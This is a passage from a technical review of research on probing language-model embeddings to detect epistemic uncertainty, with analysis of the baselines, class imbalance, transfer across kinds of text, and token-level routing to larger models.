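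In LLaMA's layer 16, the nonlinear probe has no advantage in AUROC, and the linear probe appears to extract nearly everything the nonlinear one can. In the last layer, the nonlinear probe leads by 0.02 to 0.05, depending on the pair. Much of the information is evidently still there, but a weighted sum no longer captures all of it. A plausible reason is that the last layer's activations must be in a form that the output layer can convert directly into token probabilities. Information that a context has a single right answer is of little use for that step without the answer itself. Ahdritz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

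### Could something simpler explain the scores?

A probe could reach a high AUROC for dull reasons, and Ahdritz and colleagues include several baselines to exclude them.

The simplest baseline ignores the embeddings and separates the two classes with a cut-off on the smaller model's entropy. The cut-off is tuned on the evaluation set itself, which gives the baseline a small unfair advantage. Even so, its AUROC is only 0.54 for both LLaMA pairs, 0.55 for Llama 2 and 0.59 for Pythia. For the chat version of Llama 2 it is 0.49, no better than guessing. Within the narrow band, then, the smaller model's entropy barely separates the classes, and a probe that only reconstructed that entropy from the embedding would score in the 0.50s rather than the 0.90s.

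But that comparison is slightly unequal, because the probe has trained on Wikipedia articles with labels from the larger model, while the entropy comes from a model that has had no such practice. In the second baseline, the researchers fine-tune the smaller model's output layer, the part that turns the last embedding into next-token probabilities, to imitate the larger model's distributions. They then apply a cut-off to the new entropy. The AUROC rises to 0.63 for LLaMA 7B/30B, 0.66 for 7B/65B and 0.75 for Pythia. (They give no figure for Llama 2.)

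This baseline and the last-layer probe use the same embedding and learn from the same larger model, so the difference between them is informative:

| Smaller / larger model | Fine-tuned entropy | Linear probe, last layer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B / 30B | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA 7B / 65B | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Pythia 1.4B / 12B | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.11 |

The margin is much smaller for Pythia. It is also small when measured by accuracy, with the Pythia probe at 79% and the fine-tuned baseline at 71%, compared with 83% and 67% for LLaMA 7B/30B. So the blog post's statement that the probes "greatly outperform both baselines in all cases" is fair for LLaMA but overstated for Pythia.

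Fine-tuning the output layer has a built-in limit, which helps explain why the probe does better. Suppose the smaller model's last embedding indicates that "Vänern is the largest lake in ___" requires a country, but not which of four countries, while the larger model predicts "Sweden" with certainty. However long the output layer is fine-tuned, it can do no better than divide the probability equally among the four, which leaves the entropy at 2 bits. A next-token distribution cannot show that only one answer is right and that the model lacks the information to pick it. The probe only has to classify the token as epistemic-like, which does not require identifying the country.

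On this reading, the probe outscores the fine-tuned baseline largely because it uses information that next-token probabilities can't express. The baseline's gain over plain entropy, from 0.59 to 0.75 for Pythia, would come from tokens that the smaller model could have predicted better with a better output layer. If so, a good part of what the Pythia probe detects is a mismatch between the model and this kind of text, which ordinary fine-tuning would partly fix.

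A third baseline tests whether the preceding token alone can predict the label. The probe is trained on that token's initial embedding, the vector that the smaller model looks up before any layer has processed it. This vector is the same wherever the token occurs, so it contains no information about the rest of the context. The AUROC is 0.54 for LLaMA 7B/65B, the only pair with a reported score. Since the researchers had already balanced the classes for each preceding token, a score near 0.5 mainly confirms that the balancing worked.

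Multi-word cues, such as "had a population of", become available only after the first layer combines information from different tokens, and a probe on Pythia's layer 1 already does fairly well.

The conference version also includes a comparison with an ensemble. Ahdritz and colleagues fine-tune the smaller model's output layer 14 times with different random seeds, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They then classify tokens by the mean and variance of the 14 entropies. This takes less compute than training separate models, but it is a weak substitute because all 14 versions share the rest of the network and are likely to have many of the same gaps in their knowledge.

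### How stable are the results?

Randomness in training has little effect on the probes' performance. Ahdritz and colleagues trained ten linear and ten nonlinear probes for the LLaMA 7B/65B pair, each with different starting weights and a different order of training examples. The best and worst nonlinear probes differed by only 0.002 in AUROC, and the linear probes also varied very little.

All twenty used the same filtered data, however, so this spread does not include the uncertainty from the choice of test articles or from which tokens the balancing step happened to discard. The difference between 0.94 and 0.93 for the two LLaMA pairs means little, especially as each pair has its own set of test tokens.

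Changing the larger model between training and testing also makes little difference. A linear last-layer probe trained on labels from LLaMA 30B scores 0.87 on labels from LLaMA 65B, compared with 0.88 for one trained on the 65B labels. The drop is slightly larger for the nonlinear probe, from 0.92 to 0.89. What the probe learns is therefore not specific to one larger model, though these two models share their training data and may share many other peculiarities.

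Pythia's scores are more erratic. Its developers released copies of the model saved at intermediate stages of training, which let Ahdritz and colleagues substitute less trained versions of Pythia 1.4B for the final one. These are the linear last-layer scores on Wikipedia:

| Training step of the smaller model | Linear AUROC |
|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.91 |
| 18,000 | 0.89 |
| 35,000 | 0.86 (0.76 in a second entry) |
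| 70,000 | 0.76 |
| 143,000 (final) | 0.86 |

The paper's caption describes this as the test without a gap, but the final row repeats the gapped scores exactly, so the caption is probably wrong. Step 35,000 has two entries, and the paper doesn't explain how they differ. The 0.10 swing between neighbouring versions is far larger than any variation across the LLaMA seeds, which suggests that the final Pythia score of 0.86 is less precise than its two decimal places imply. The nonlinear probe also failed repeatedly on the earliest version, with an AUROC of 0.54.

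Surprisingly, the least trained model has the best linear score. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that a worse small model makes uncertain predictions on more tokens that are obviously predictable, and that these tokens pass the filter and make the test easier. If so, AUROC can't measure how well a model represents its own epistemic uncertainty, because a model could improve in every respect and still score lower once the easy cases drop out of its test.

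### Repetitions on newer models

LLaMA, Llama 2 and Pythia all date from 2023, and no work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the gapped classification on newer models. Most research on probes and uncertainty has a different target. *From Signals to Transfer*, a 2026 study of probe-based uncertainty estimation, describes the field as predicting whether a model's responses are correct or factual. Such a probe can succeed without separating the two kinds of uncertainty, because practically all the uncertainty on a question with one known answer is epistemic.

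Later papers do not always cite the 2024 result accurately. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists it as evidence that hidden states can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty "without labels". The probes did need a label for every training token, which came from the larger model rather than from human annotators.

The closest thing to a replication is a comparison by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues in 2026, which includes Qwen models of up to 14 billion weights and the recent Delphi family. They adapted the probe to predict their KL estimate of the reducible loss, and let validation data choose between the middle and the final layer. Their measure is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the test average, and negative for worse ones. For the largest smaller model in each family, the results were:

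| Family | Linear probe, R² | Smaller model's entropy, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| DataDecide | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| Qwen | −1.35 | 0.10 |
| Delphi | −1.59 | 0.12 |

The probe lost to plain entropy in all four families, and on Qwen and Delphi it did much worse than a predictor with no information. This test differs from the 2024 one in almost every respect, so the two results may not contradict each other. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not balance the classes or leave a gap between them. They also used no entropy band, so the entropy baseline kept the correlation that Ahdritz and colleagues had deliberately removed.

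The amount of training data is probably the most important difference. Each probe learned from 1,152 contexts from 36 passages of web text, whereas the 2024 probes used more than 65,000 articles. An embedding in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model has 5,120 numbers, so that probe had over four times as many weights as training examples. Such a probe can fit its training data closely and still predict badly on new data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that the comparison depends on this fixed amount of training data and on the fitting procedure.

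R² also drops when a probe ranks the tokens correctly but gets the size of the KL divergence wrong, whereas AUROC measures only the ranking. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report rank correlations for entropy and ensemble spread but not for the probe. Their result is good evidence that a linear probe needs far more than a thousand or so examples to estimate missing knowledge in bits. It doesn't show whether a probe trained on as much data as was used in 2024 would reach 0.9 on a Qwen model.

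## Is the probe accurate enough for ordinary, unfiltered text?

On ordinary text, the linear probes of 2024 would either raise many false alarms or miss nearly all their target tokens. Their scores above 0.9 come from test sets with no ambiguous tokens and equal class sizes. Someone running the probe on new text can't recreate these conditions, because removing ambiguous tokens and balancing the classes both require the larger model's entropy. They can still apply the entropy band, since the smaller model's own entropy is always available. Ahdritz and colleagues accept that the difference between the test sets and ordinary text makes these classifiers unusable in practice.

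Balancing doesn't only flatter the probe. It also removes clues from the preceding token, which a probe could legitimately use on real text.

### Closing the gap

Ahdritz and colleagues also test the probes without the gap, dividing all tokens in the 2 to 3 bit band at 1 bit of larger-model entropy and still balancing the classes. For LLaMA 7B/65B, the linear probe on layer 16 reaches an AUROC of 0.83 and an accuracy of 75%, down from 0.93 and 85% with the gap. The nonlinear probe does slightly better, at 0.85 and 77%. Both are still much better than a cut-off on the smaller model's entropy, which scores 0.58 and 56%.

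Most of the drop comes from borderline tokens, such as those with 0.95 or 1.05 bits of larger-model entropy, which no probe could reliably tell apart. Near the boundary, the nonlinear last-layer probe is about 50% accurate. Retesting the same probe without the tokens between 0.2 and 2 bits raised its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 and its accuracy from 76% to 84%, close to the scores of probes trained with a gap.

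Mistakes near the boundary are not very serious, because tokens just above and just below it need similar treatment. The position of the boundary also matters little. With last-layer embeddings, the linear probe's AUROC is 0.80 for a boundary at 1 bit, 0.83 at 0.5 bits and 0.82 at 0.2 bits. This is probably because the larger model's entropy is above 2 bits for most tokens in the band, so moving the boundary reclassifies only a few of them.

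### What happens when the classes are unequal

Balancing the classes hides the bigger problem that epistemic-like tokens are rare in the natural data. Their rarity doesn't affect AUROC, but it lowers the share of the detector's flags that are correct.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose 5% of the tokens in the band are epistemic-like and the probe classifies 75% of each class correctly. Among 2,000 tokens there are 100 epistemic-like ones, of which the probe flags 75. It also wrongly flags a quarter of the other 1,900, or 475 tokens. The share of correct flags is

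75 / (75 + 475) ≈ 14%.

About six out of seven flags are false alarms. Even if the probe classified 86% of each class correctly, as in the best gapped test, only 24% of its flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct, a probe that finds the same 75 tokens could wrongly flag at most 75 of the 1,900 tokens it should leave unflagged, or about 4%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a program that never flags anything would be 95% accurate.

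With a stricter cut-off on its output, the probe raises fewer false alarms but misses more epistemic-like tokens. In the illustration, 14% of the probe's flags are correct (its precision), and it flags 75% of the epistemic-like tokens (its recall).

### Predicting the entropy on unbalanced data

Ahdritz and colleagues also tested natural class sizes, in an appendix that gets little attention in the main paper. Since the best threshold for "near-zero" entropy differs between kinds of text, they trained regressions to predict the larger model's entropy as a number. The data were Wikipedia tokens in the 2 to 3 bit band, without balancing, for LLaMA 7B/65B. They then used each regression as a classifier by applying a cut-off to its predictions. With a cut-off of 1 bit, the results were:

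| Predictor | Mean squared error | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model's entropy | 0.39 | – | – |
| Linear | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Linear, with penalty | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Linear, with penalty and upsampling | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Nonlinear | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Nonlinear, with penalty | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Nonlinear, with penalty and upsampling | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

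The plain linear regression is barely better than assuming that the larger model has the same entropy as the smaller one, and it misses 98% of the tokens it should find. The nonlinear regression has a clearly lower error and much better recall. If it should find 100 of 2,000 tokens, it would flag about 20, of which 14 would be correct, and miss the other 86 of the 100.

The low recall partly results from how regression works. Least squares pushes a prediction towards the average of all cases with similar inputs. In a group of similar-looking tokens where the larger model has 0.1 bits of entropy on 30% and 2.4 bits on the rest, the best prediction for each token is the average, 1.71 bits. A cut-off of 1 bit therefore flags none of them, even though epistemic-like tokens are six times as common in this group as in the earlier illustration. The prediction falls below 1 bit only when epistemic-like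 tokens make up more than about 61% of the group. Recall of 0.02 therefore does not mean that the linear regression ranks tokens no better than chance. A cut-off above 1 bit might have found many more tokens at lower precision, but Ahdritz and colleagues report only cut-offs of 1 bit and below.

The researchers tried to correct the imbalance in two ways. The first, upsampling, makes rare low-entropy tokens a larger share of the training data. If H is the larger model's entropy, a randomly drawn token enters the training set with probability

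min{1, 1 / max(ε, αH)},

where α and ε are adjustable constants. With α = 2 and a small ε, for example, every token below 0.5 bits gets in, but only one in five tokens at 2.5 bits does. If 5% of tokens were near zero and the rest near 2.5 bits, the near-zero share would rise to about 21%.

Upsampling can make a regression predict low entropy too often, so the second change penalises underestimates. For a prediction x and a true value y, the loss becomes

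(x − y)² + β · max(y − x, 0)²,

with β another adjustable constant. If β is 3, predicting 1 bit too little costs four times as much as predicting 1 bit too much.

The penalty alone raised the nonlinear regression's precision from 0.70 to 0.74 but lowered its recall from 0.14 to 0.11. Adding upsampling increased recall to 0.27, but about half the flags were wrong. The linear regression with both changes found 26% of the tokens at a precision of 0.38. Its squared error was also well above that of the smaller model's entropy, which is unsurprising because the changes favor rare tokens over low average error. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the regressions need more work before anyone can use them on unbalanced data.

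### What a flag could be used for

How much these error rates matter depends on the use. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest highlighting flagged tokens for the reader, or rewinding and resampling when a token is flagged. They also suggest fine-tuning models to avoid such tokens, which might help where human supervisors cannot check an answer.

Highlighting needs high precision, since readers would soon ignore marks that are wrong six times out of seven. The nonlinear regression would mostly be right about the tokens it marks, but it misses so many epistemic-like tokens that readers could not treat unmarked text as safe.

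If the smaller model gives four countries equal probability after "Vänern is the largest lake in", a second sample is correct only a quarter of the time, just like the first. Resampling can help if the program rewinds far enough for the model to write a sentence that does not need the country. In fine-tuning, regular false alarms could teach a model to avoid harmless words.

All these uses involve text the model generates, but the tests used text written by people. Ahdritz and colleagues give an example in which LLaMA 7B continues a Wikipedia passage, and compare its entropies with LLaMA 30B's, but they report no probe scores for generated text.

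Passing a flagged token to a larger model avoids some of these problems. The larger model may get the country right, and a false alarm wastes some computation but usually doesn't make the text worse. Low precision is therefore acceptable here, provided the larger model is available and not too slow to call.

### Routing single tokens to a larger model

Research on token-level routing has developed this idea since 2025. A small model writes most of the text, and a router decides at each token whether a larger model should take over. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained such a router for two reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with 1.5 and 32 billion weights.

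The labelling process starts with answers written by the larger model. Wherever the small model would have chosen a different next token, the larger model continues the sentence twice, once from its own token and once from the small model's. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, then compares the two sentences. It labels the difference "divergent" if the meaning, reasoning or conclusion changes, and "neutral" if only the wording changes, as with "let's" and "let us".

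This distinction resembles that between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, because a difference is neutral when several continuations are acceptable. But the labels do not depend on entropy, so they also cover tokens on which the small model is confidently wrong. Labelling 7.6 million tokens took 448 GPU-hours.

The labels also provide real base rates. The two models chose different tokens in 10.8% of cases, and only 4.9% of all tokens were divergent. The divergent share was 2.8% in mathematics, 4.7% in code and 9.7% in question answering. These figures cover all tokens, not just those in an entropy band, but they show that a class that makes up around 5% of tokens is realistic for this kind of task.

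The router is a neural network with 56 million weights, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on LLaMA 7B. Its inputs are the small model's last-layer embedding, its 100 highest output scores and the vector for the token it has chosen. Fu and colleagues handle the imbalance by giving errors on the rare class more weight in training. They then set the router's cut-off on validation data according to how often the user is willing to call the larger model. The tests used competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science questions and programming problems:

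| System | AIME accuracy | Average accuracy, three benchmarks | Average weights used per token | Time per AIME problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 12% | 10% | 1.5 billion | 199 s |
| 14-billion-weight model | 48% | 43% | 14 billion | 328 s |
| R2R | 55% | 46% | 5.6 billion | 218 s |
| Larger model | 57% | 50% | 32 billion | 498 s |

R2R called the larger model for about 12% of tokens on AIME. If the 2.8% divergence rate for mathematics also held there, more than three-quarters of those calls were unnecessary. The system still came close to the larger model's accuracy, which suggests that routing can tolerate false alarms.

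Two further tests are relevant to the 2024 probes. When the router received only the embedding, AIME accuracy fell from 55% to 42%, with slightly more calls to the larger model. So even a large nonlinear router did not extract everything useful from the last layer. When Fu and colleagues trained the router to detect every difference between the models, including neutral ones, accuracy fell to 40%. The AIME set has only 60 problems, so each drop is eight or nine problems, but both suggest that the choice of inputs and labels matters. All the experiments used greedy decoding, where each model always picks its most probable token, so they do not cover ordinary random sampling.

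Other routers use labels that take less computation to produce, or no labels at all. *CITER* (2025) compares each model's next token with a reference answer. The label favours the small model if its token matches, and the larger model if only the larger model's token matches. This needs no third model as judge, but it can count a harmless difference in wording against the small model. *PyroDash* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a company paper, uses no separate router. It trains the small model to produce a special token when it needs help, and the larger model then completes the answer. In one setting, accuracy was 54.55% with 1.9% of tokens from the larger model. But the larger model was called on only about one question in 80, so nearly all of this accuracy must come from the small model and its extra training.

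Finding the right token does not guarantee a better answer. *FutureBridge* (2026) trains a ranker to choose a token that the small model can use, because the small model may be unable to continue well from the one the larger model prefers. In the *MentorCollab* (2026) experiments, earlier collaboration methods rarely gained more than one or two percentage points and often did worse than the small model alone. The main tests limited answers to 512 tokens, which disadvantages long-winded reasoning models, so these results do not directly contradict those of R2R, which allowed up to 32,000 tokens.

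Speed is another difficulty, because constant switching between models disrupts the way servers process several requests together. *TokenRouter* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original R2R code ran at 55 tokens per second with one request at a time, compared with 40 for the larger model alone. With four requests at a time, R2R ran at 90 and the larger model at 145. The paper's redesigned server raised R2R to 245 tokens per second. Co-LLM, another routing method, reached 76 on the same server, compared with 135 for its larger model alone.

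## Does a probe trained on one kind of text work on another?

A linear probe could score well on Wikipedia by learning the stock phrases of its articles, because balancing the preceding tokens removes only the clues in single tokens. Such a probe should fail on code, where those phrases rarely occur, while a probe that detects something the smaller model computes for all kinds of text should still work.

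Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes only on Wikipedia and tested them on three parts of the Pile: code from GitHub (a website for sharing software), posts from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer forums) and EuroParl (a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings). They labelled and filtered the new text as in the gapped Wikipedia test, so the two sets of scores are comparable.

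### Code, parliamentary debates and forum posts

These are the AUROCs of the linear probes. The middle-layer rows (16 for LLaMA, 8 for Pythia) are the paper's main results:

| Smaller / larger model | Layer | Wikipedia | Code | EuroParl | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B / 30B | 16 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B / 30B | last | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA 7B / 65B | 16 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
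| LLaMA 7B / 65B | last | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Pythia 1.4B / 12B | 8 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 1.4B / 12B | last | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Every probe score is above chance and beats a cut-off on the smaller model's entropy, which scores only 0.51 to 0.61 on the new texts, so the probes can't depend on patterns specific to Wikipedia alone. The smallest gap is on EuroParl, where the last-layer LLaMA 7B/30B probe scores 0.65 against 0.61 for entropy, though both classify 59% of tokens correctly.

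The losses are still large. Subtracting the AUROC from 1 gives the share of epistemic-aleatoric pairs that a probe ranks in the wrong order. For LLaMA 7B/30B in layer 16, this share is 6% on Wikipedia, 12% on Stack Exchange, 18% on code and 21% on EuroParl. For Pythia in layer 8, it rises from 13% on Wikipedia to 33% on code. Ahdritz and colleagues write that the classifiers "perform nearly as well outside of their training distribution", but this is at best true only of the LLaMA results on Stack Exchange.

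They also claim that probes trained on Wikipedia transfer to domains such as code with an AUROC above 0.8. Among the linear probes, only the one for LLaMA 7B/30B scores above 0.8 on code. The 7B/65B probe scores just below that, and the best Pythia probe scores 0.75. The nonlinear probes on layer 16 score 0.84 and 0.82 on code for the two LLaMA pairs, but the best nonlinear Pythia probe scores only 0.77. Across all three new kinds of text, four of the nine middle-layer linear scores are above 0.8.

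Stack Exchange is probably the easiest of the three because most of it is English prose. The code set also contains some prose, such as a plain-English tutorial on connecting a circuit board to an online platform. Other labelled examples in the paper from this set include a table of numbers, part of a file that describes a program's window, and some Python code. Ahdritz and colleagues do not report separate scores for prose and code, so the probes may score below 0.82 on code alone.

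The EuroParl scores are the least reliable. This set is much smaller than the other two, and Ahdritz and colleagues warn that results on it vary much more from one probe to the next. LLaMA 7B/65B does slightly better on EuroParl than on code and 7B/30B does slightly worse, but with this much variation, neither difference supports a conclusion.

Code might be harder for any probe, so a lower score on code does not necessarily mean that the probe transfers badly. Checking this would require a probe trained and tested on code, which the paper does not include, but its results allow a similar comparison for the Pile as a whole. When tested on the Pile, a linear last-layer probe scores 0.93 if it was trained on the Pile with labels from LLaMA 65B, and 0.76 if it was trained on Wikipedia with labels from LLaMA 30B. The different labels explain little of this gap, since they lower the score on Wikipedia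 by only 0.01. Most of the gap must come from the training text, either because the Pile contains a different kind of text or because it supplied several times as much.

To flag tokens, a user also needs a cut-off on the probe's output, and the cut-off seems to survive the move. The layer-16 probe for LLaMA 7B/30B classifies 75% of tokens correctly on code, 71% on EuroParl and 80% on Stack Exchange. If the probe's scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible accuracy at a given AUROC is

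accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For AUROCs of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.88 this gives 74%, 72% and 80%, almost exactly the reported figures. The probe therefore loses accuracy because it ranks the tokens less well, and a new cut-off would hardly help, at least while the classes are balanced.

### No layer is best everywhere

For LLaMA, the linear probe does better on layer 16, a middle layer, than on the last layer for all four kinds of text. The gain is 0.04 or 0.05 on Wikipedia, 0.06 on code, 0.05 on Stack Exchange and 0.12 to 0.14 on EuroParl. Ahdritz and colleagues note that middle layers tend to help even more on new text than on Wikipedia. That is clearly true of EuroParl, but the gains on code and Stack Exchange exceed the gain on Wikipedia by at most 0.02.

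A possible explanation for this pattern is that the last layer has to prepare the prediction of particular tokens, which differ between an English encyclopedia and a French speech, but Pythia's results don't fit it. Pythia's middle layer scores higher than its last layer on EuroParl (0.76 to 0.68) but lower on code (0.67 to 0.75), and the two are equal on Stack Exchange.

Someone who chose the Pythia layer by its Wikipedia score would pick layer 8, gaining 0.01 on Wikipedia but losing 0.08 on code. Ahdritz and colleagues call their own choice of layer for the Pythia transfer tests suboptimal. Checking the layers on labelled examples of the new text would avoid this mistake, but anyone with enough of those examples could also use them to train the probe.

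Unfamiliar text can't explain Pythia's weak result on code either, because the model's own training data include GitHub code.

### New labels and an early checkpoint

Changing the larger model matters much less than changing the text. The linear last-layer probe that had learned from LLaMA 30B's labels held up against LLaMA 65B's labels on Wikipedia, and Ahdritz and colleagues found that it does so on the other texts too:

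| Labels used in training | Wikipedia | Code | EuroParl | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

On code, the probe trained on the "wrong" labels is even 0.01 better. A developer could therefore save computation by labelling the training text with the 30B model. But all these tests use LLaMA 7B as the smaller model. A different smaller model needs a new probe, because a probe's weights are fitted to one model's embeddings, and the same position in another model's embedding generally has a different meaning.

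A more worrying result comes from the step-9,000 version of Pythia 1.4B, about 6% of the way through training. In the tests by Ahdritz and colleagues, this version had the best linear score on Wikipedia, but its probe transfers much worse to code and Stack Exchange than the final model's:

| Version of Pythia 1.4B | Wikipedia | Code | EuroParl | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 9,000 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
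| Final | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

On code, the early version's probe performs close to chance. A probe that relied on Wikipedia's phrasing would produce this pattern, and its Wikipedia score wouldn't reveal the problem. The final model's embeddings evidently support something more general, which suggests that the smaller model acquires it during training.

I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, because the Pythia scores vary erratically between checkpoints even on Wikipedia. Another possible reason for the failure is that at step 9,000 the model does not yet compute anything on code that distinguishes predictable tokens from open ones, in which case no probe could find it. A probe trained on code at the same checkpoint would test this. If it scored well, the information was there and the Wikipedia probe missed it.

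### Probes that predict correct answers

Most later work on transfer concerns correctness probes, which predict whether a model's answer will be right. Unlike the 2024 probes, they should flag a model's confident errors, such as placing Lake Vänern in Finland. Still, both kinds of probe apply weights to the same sort of embeddings, and both could learn patterns specific to their training text.

The most systematic comparison is *From Signals to Transfer*, from June 2026. Its transfer tests use seven sets of about 1,000 questions each, in three formats. TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA ask for short factual answers, BoolQ and StrategyQA for yes or no, and CommonsenseQA and ARC for a choice among options. The researchers let a model answer the questions, marked the answers right or wrong, and trained a linear probe on one dataset at a time. They then tested it on datasets with the same format and on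 datasets with a different one. They repeated this with 19 kinds of input to the probe. Some average AUROCs for Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025, are:

| Input to the linear probe | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer embedding of the last answer token | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Embedding averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.55 |
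| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Entropy alone | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The lookback ratio measures how much the model attends to the question compared with the answer it has written so far. It transfers best within a format and is barely better than guessing across formats. The last-layer embedding also loses most of its value across formats. A probe's weights define a direction in embedding space, and the direction that separates right from wrong answers to trivia questions evidently does not work for multiple-choice questions. The format itself may be the cause, because embeddings at the end of a person's name and at the end of "Answer: B" differ in many ways unrelated to knowledge.

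Internal variance hardly suffers at all. It consists of only three numbers. Two of them measure how much the embeddings differ from layer to layer, and the third is the average entropy over the answer. One of the layer measures, the circular variance, takes the answer's average embedding h_l in each layer l from 0 to L, scales it to length 1 and averages the results:

circular variance = 1 − ‖ (1/(L+1)) Σ h_l / ‖h_l‖ ‖.

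This measure is 0 if the embeddings point the same way in every layer and 1 if they cancel out. A linear probe on three numbers has only three weights and a constant, so it can learn little that is specific to the format of multiple-choice questions.

Compressing a probe's input does not guarantee that the probe will work on another dataset, as the entropy row shows. A linear probe with a single number as input can learn little more than whether high values mean right or wrong answers. If that relation is reversed in the new dataset, the probe ranks the answers backwards and its AUROC drops below 0.5. The researchers describe such reversals for the individual layer measures, and the entropy scores of 0.39 and 0.42 look like the same problem.

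When they repeated the tests on Gemma 3 12B, embeddings and attention again lost most of their advantage when the format changed, but the ranking of the inputs changed a lot. So there is good evidence that a high score on familiar data is a poor guide to transfer, but weaker evidence that internal variance is the input to use.

A similar limit appears when a probe predicts success from the question alone. In 2025, researchers trained linear probes on embeddings from the end of the question, before the model began its answer, in three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Probes trained on TriviaQA also worked on other sets of factual questions, where they predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did. They did poorly on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. This makes sense if the probe detects whether the model has stored a fact, since solving a mathematics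 problem depends largely on steps the model has not yet carried out.

### From short answers to long ones

A harder test is to move from benchmark questions to paragraphs of free text. For *From Signals to Transfer*, the researchers pooled all seven datasets, trained probes on roughly 7,000 answers and applied them to descriptions of people, books, cities, films and other subjects. They used one language model to split each description into single factual claims and another to judge whether each claim was true. The average AUROCs over eight subject areas were:

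| Model that wrote the text | Last-layer embedding probe | Internal-variance probe | Entropy without a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The embedding probes are not much better than guessing, although their training data covered three formats. The internal-variance probes do better on two of the three models, but they never beat plain entropy, which is one of their three inputs and needs no training. On average, then, training the probes brought no improvement over using entropy alone. The researchers still regard these probes as a useful starting point when the new text has no labels, but they concede that methods without training are often as good or better.

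The 2024 probes still clearly outperformed entropy on new text, for example scoring 0.82 against 0.52 on code. The entropy band puts entropy at a disadvantage in this comparison, but it also means the 2024 probes can't just be reconstructing entropy, which may be nearly all that an internal-variance probe does.

The embeddings can come from a different model than the one that wrote the text. When the researchers passed Qwen3-8B's claims through the smaller Qwen3-4B and used an internal-variance probe trained on that model, the average was 0.69, slightly better than with Qwen3-8B's own activations. For Gemma's claims, switching to Qwen3-4B raised the average from 0.59 to 0.63. This is useful for checking text from a model whose activations are not public. It also suggests that such a probe mostly detects claims that are obscure or unlikely for language models in general, rather than gaps in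 the writing model's own knowledge. The approach can also fail badly, as it did when Gemma processed Qwen3-8B's claims and the lookback-ratio probe scored 0.44.

### Training for text the probe has not seen

More labels from the original domain help mainly in that domain. In another part of the same study, the researchers trained probes on claims from Qwen3-8B's short biographies, using last-layer embeddings, and tested them on biographies and on the eight other sets:

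| Probe and number of labelled claims | Biographies | Average of the other eight sets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 64 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Linear, 128 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Nonlinear, 128 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Linear, 256 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

Quadrupling the number of labels adds 0.13 on biographies but only 0.04 elsewhere. With 128 labels, the nonlinear probe is slightly better than the linear one on biographies and worse on everything else, which is typical of a classifier that has learned peculiarities of its training set. *From Signals to Transfer* also reports that larger probes generally transferred less well in the benchmark tests.

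In the 2024 results of Ahdritz and colleagues, by contrast, the nonlinear probe on LLaMA's layer 16 did as well as the linear one or slightly better on all three new kinds of text. In the last layer, it scored 0.73 on EuroParl with the 30B labels, while the linear probe scored 0.65. The most likely reason is the amount of data. Even a probe with millions of weights has difficulty fitting chance patterns in the training set when it is trained on more than 65,000 articles, but it can easily fit them when trained on 128 claims. A linear probe is thus the safer choice when labels are scarce, but simpler probes do not always transfer better.

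The kind of label may matter as well. In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's confidence in its answer instead of whether the answer was right. To measure confidence, they sampled several answers to a question from the model and grouped those with compatible meanings. They then gave the same model a multiple-choice question with these groups and "None of the above" as the options. The probability the model gave an option was its confidence score, and the probe learned to predict that score from a middle layer.

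On Qwen2.5-32B, this probe did about as well on familiar data as one trained on right and wrong answers, and substantially better on data from a different source. Cao and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The Brier score penalises poor calibration as well as poor ranking, so part of the improvement may be in calibration. They take the result as a sign that their own score is closer to what the model represents internally. A simpler explanation is that a number between 0 and 1 gives the probe more information per example than a yes or no, and is less affected by lucky guesses. The 2024 labels also come from a model's confidence, but a larger model's. Nobody seems to have trained a probe on those labels as graded values, without the gap, and tested it on new kinds of text.

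## Can a model's readiness to copy a hint reveal what it does not know?

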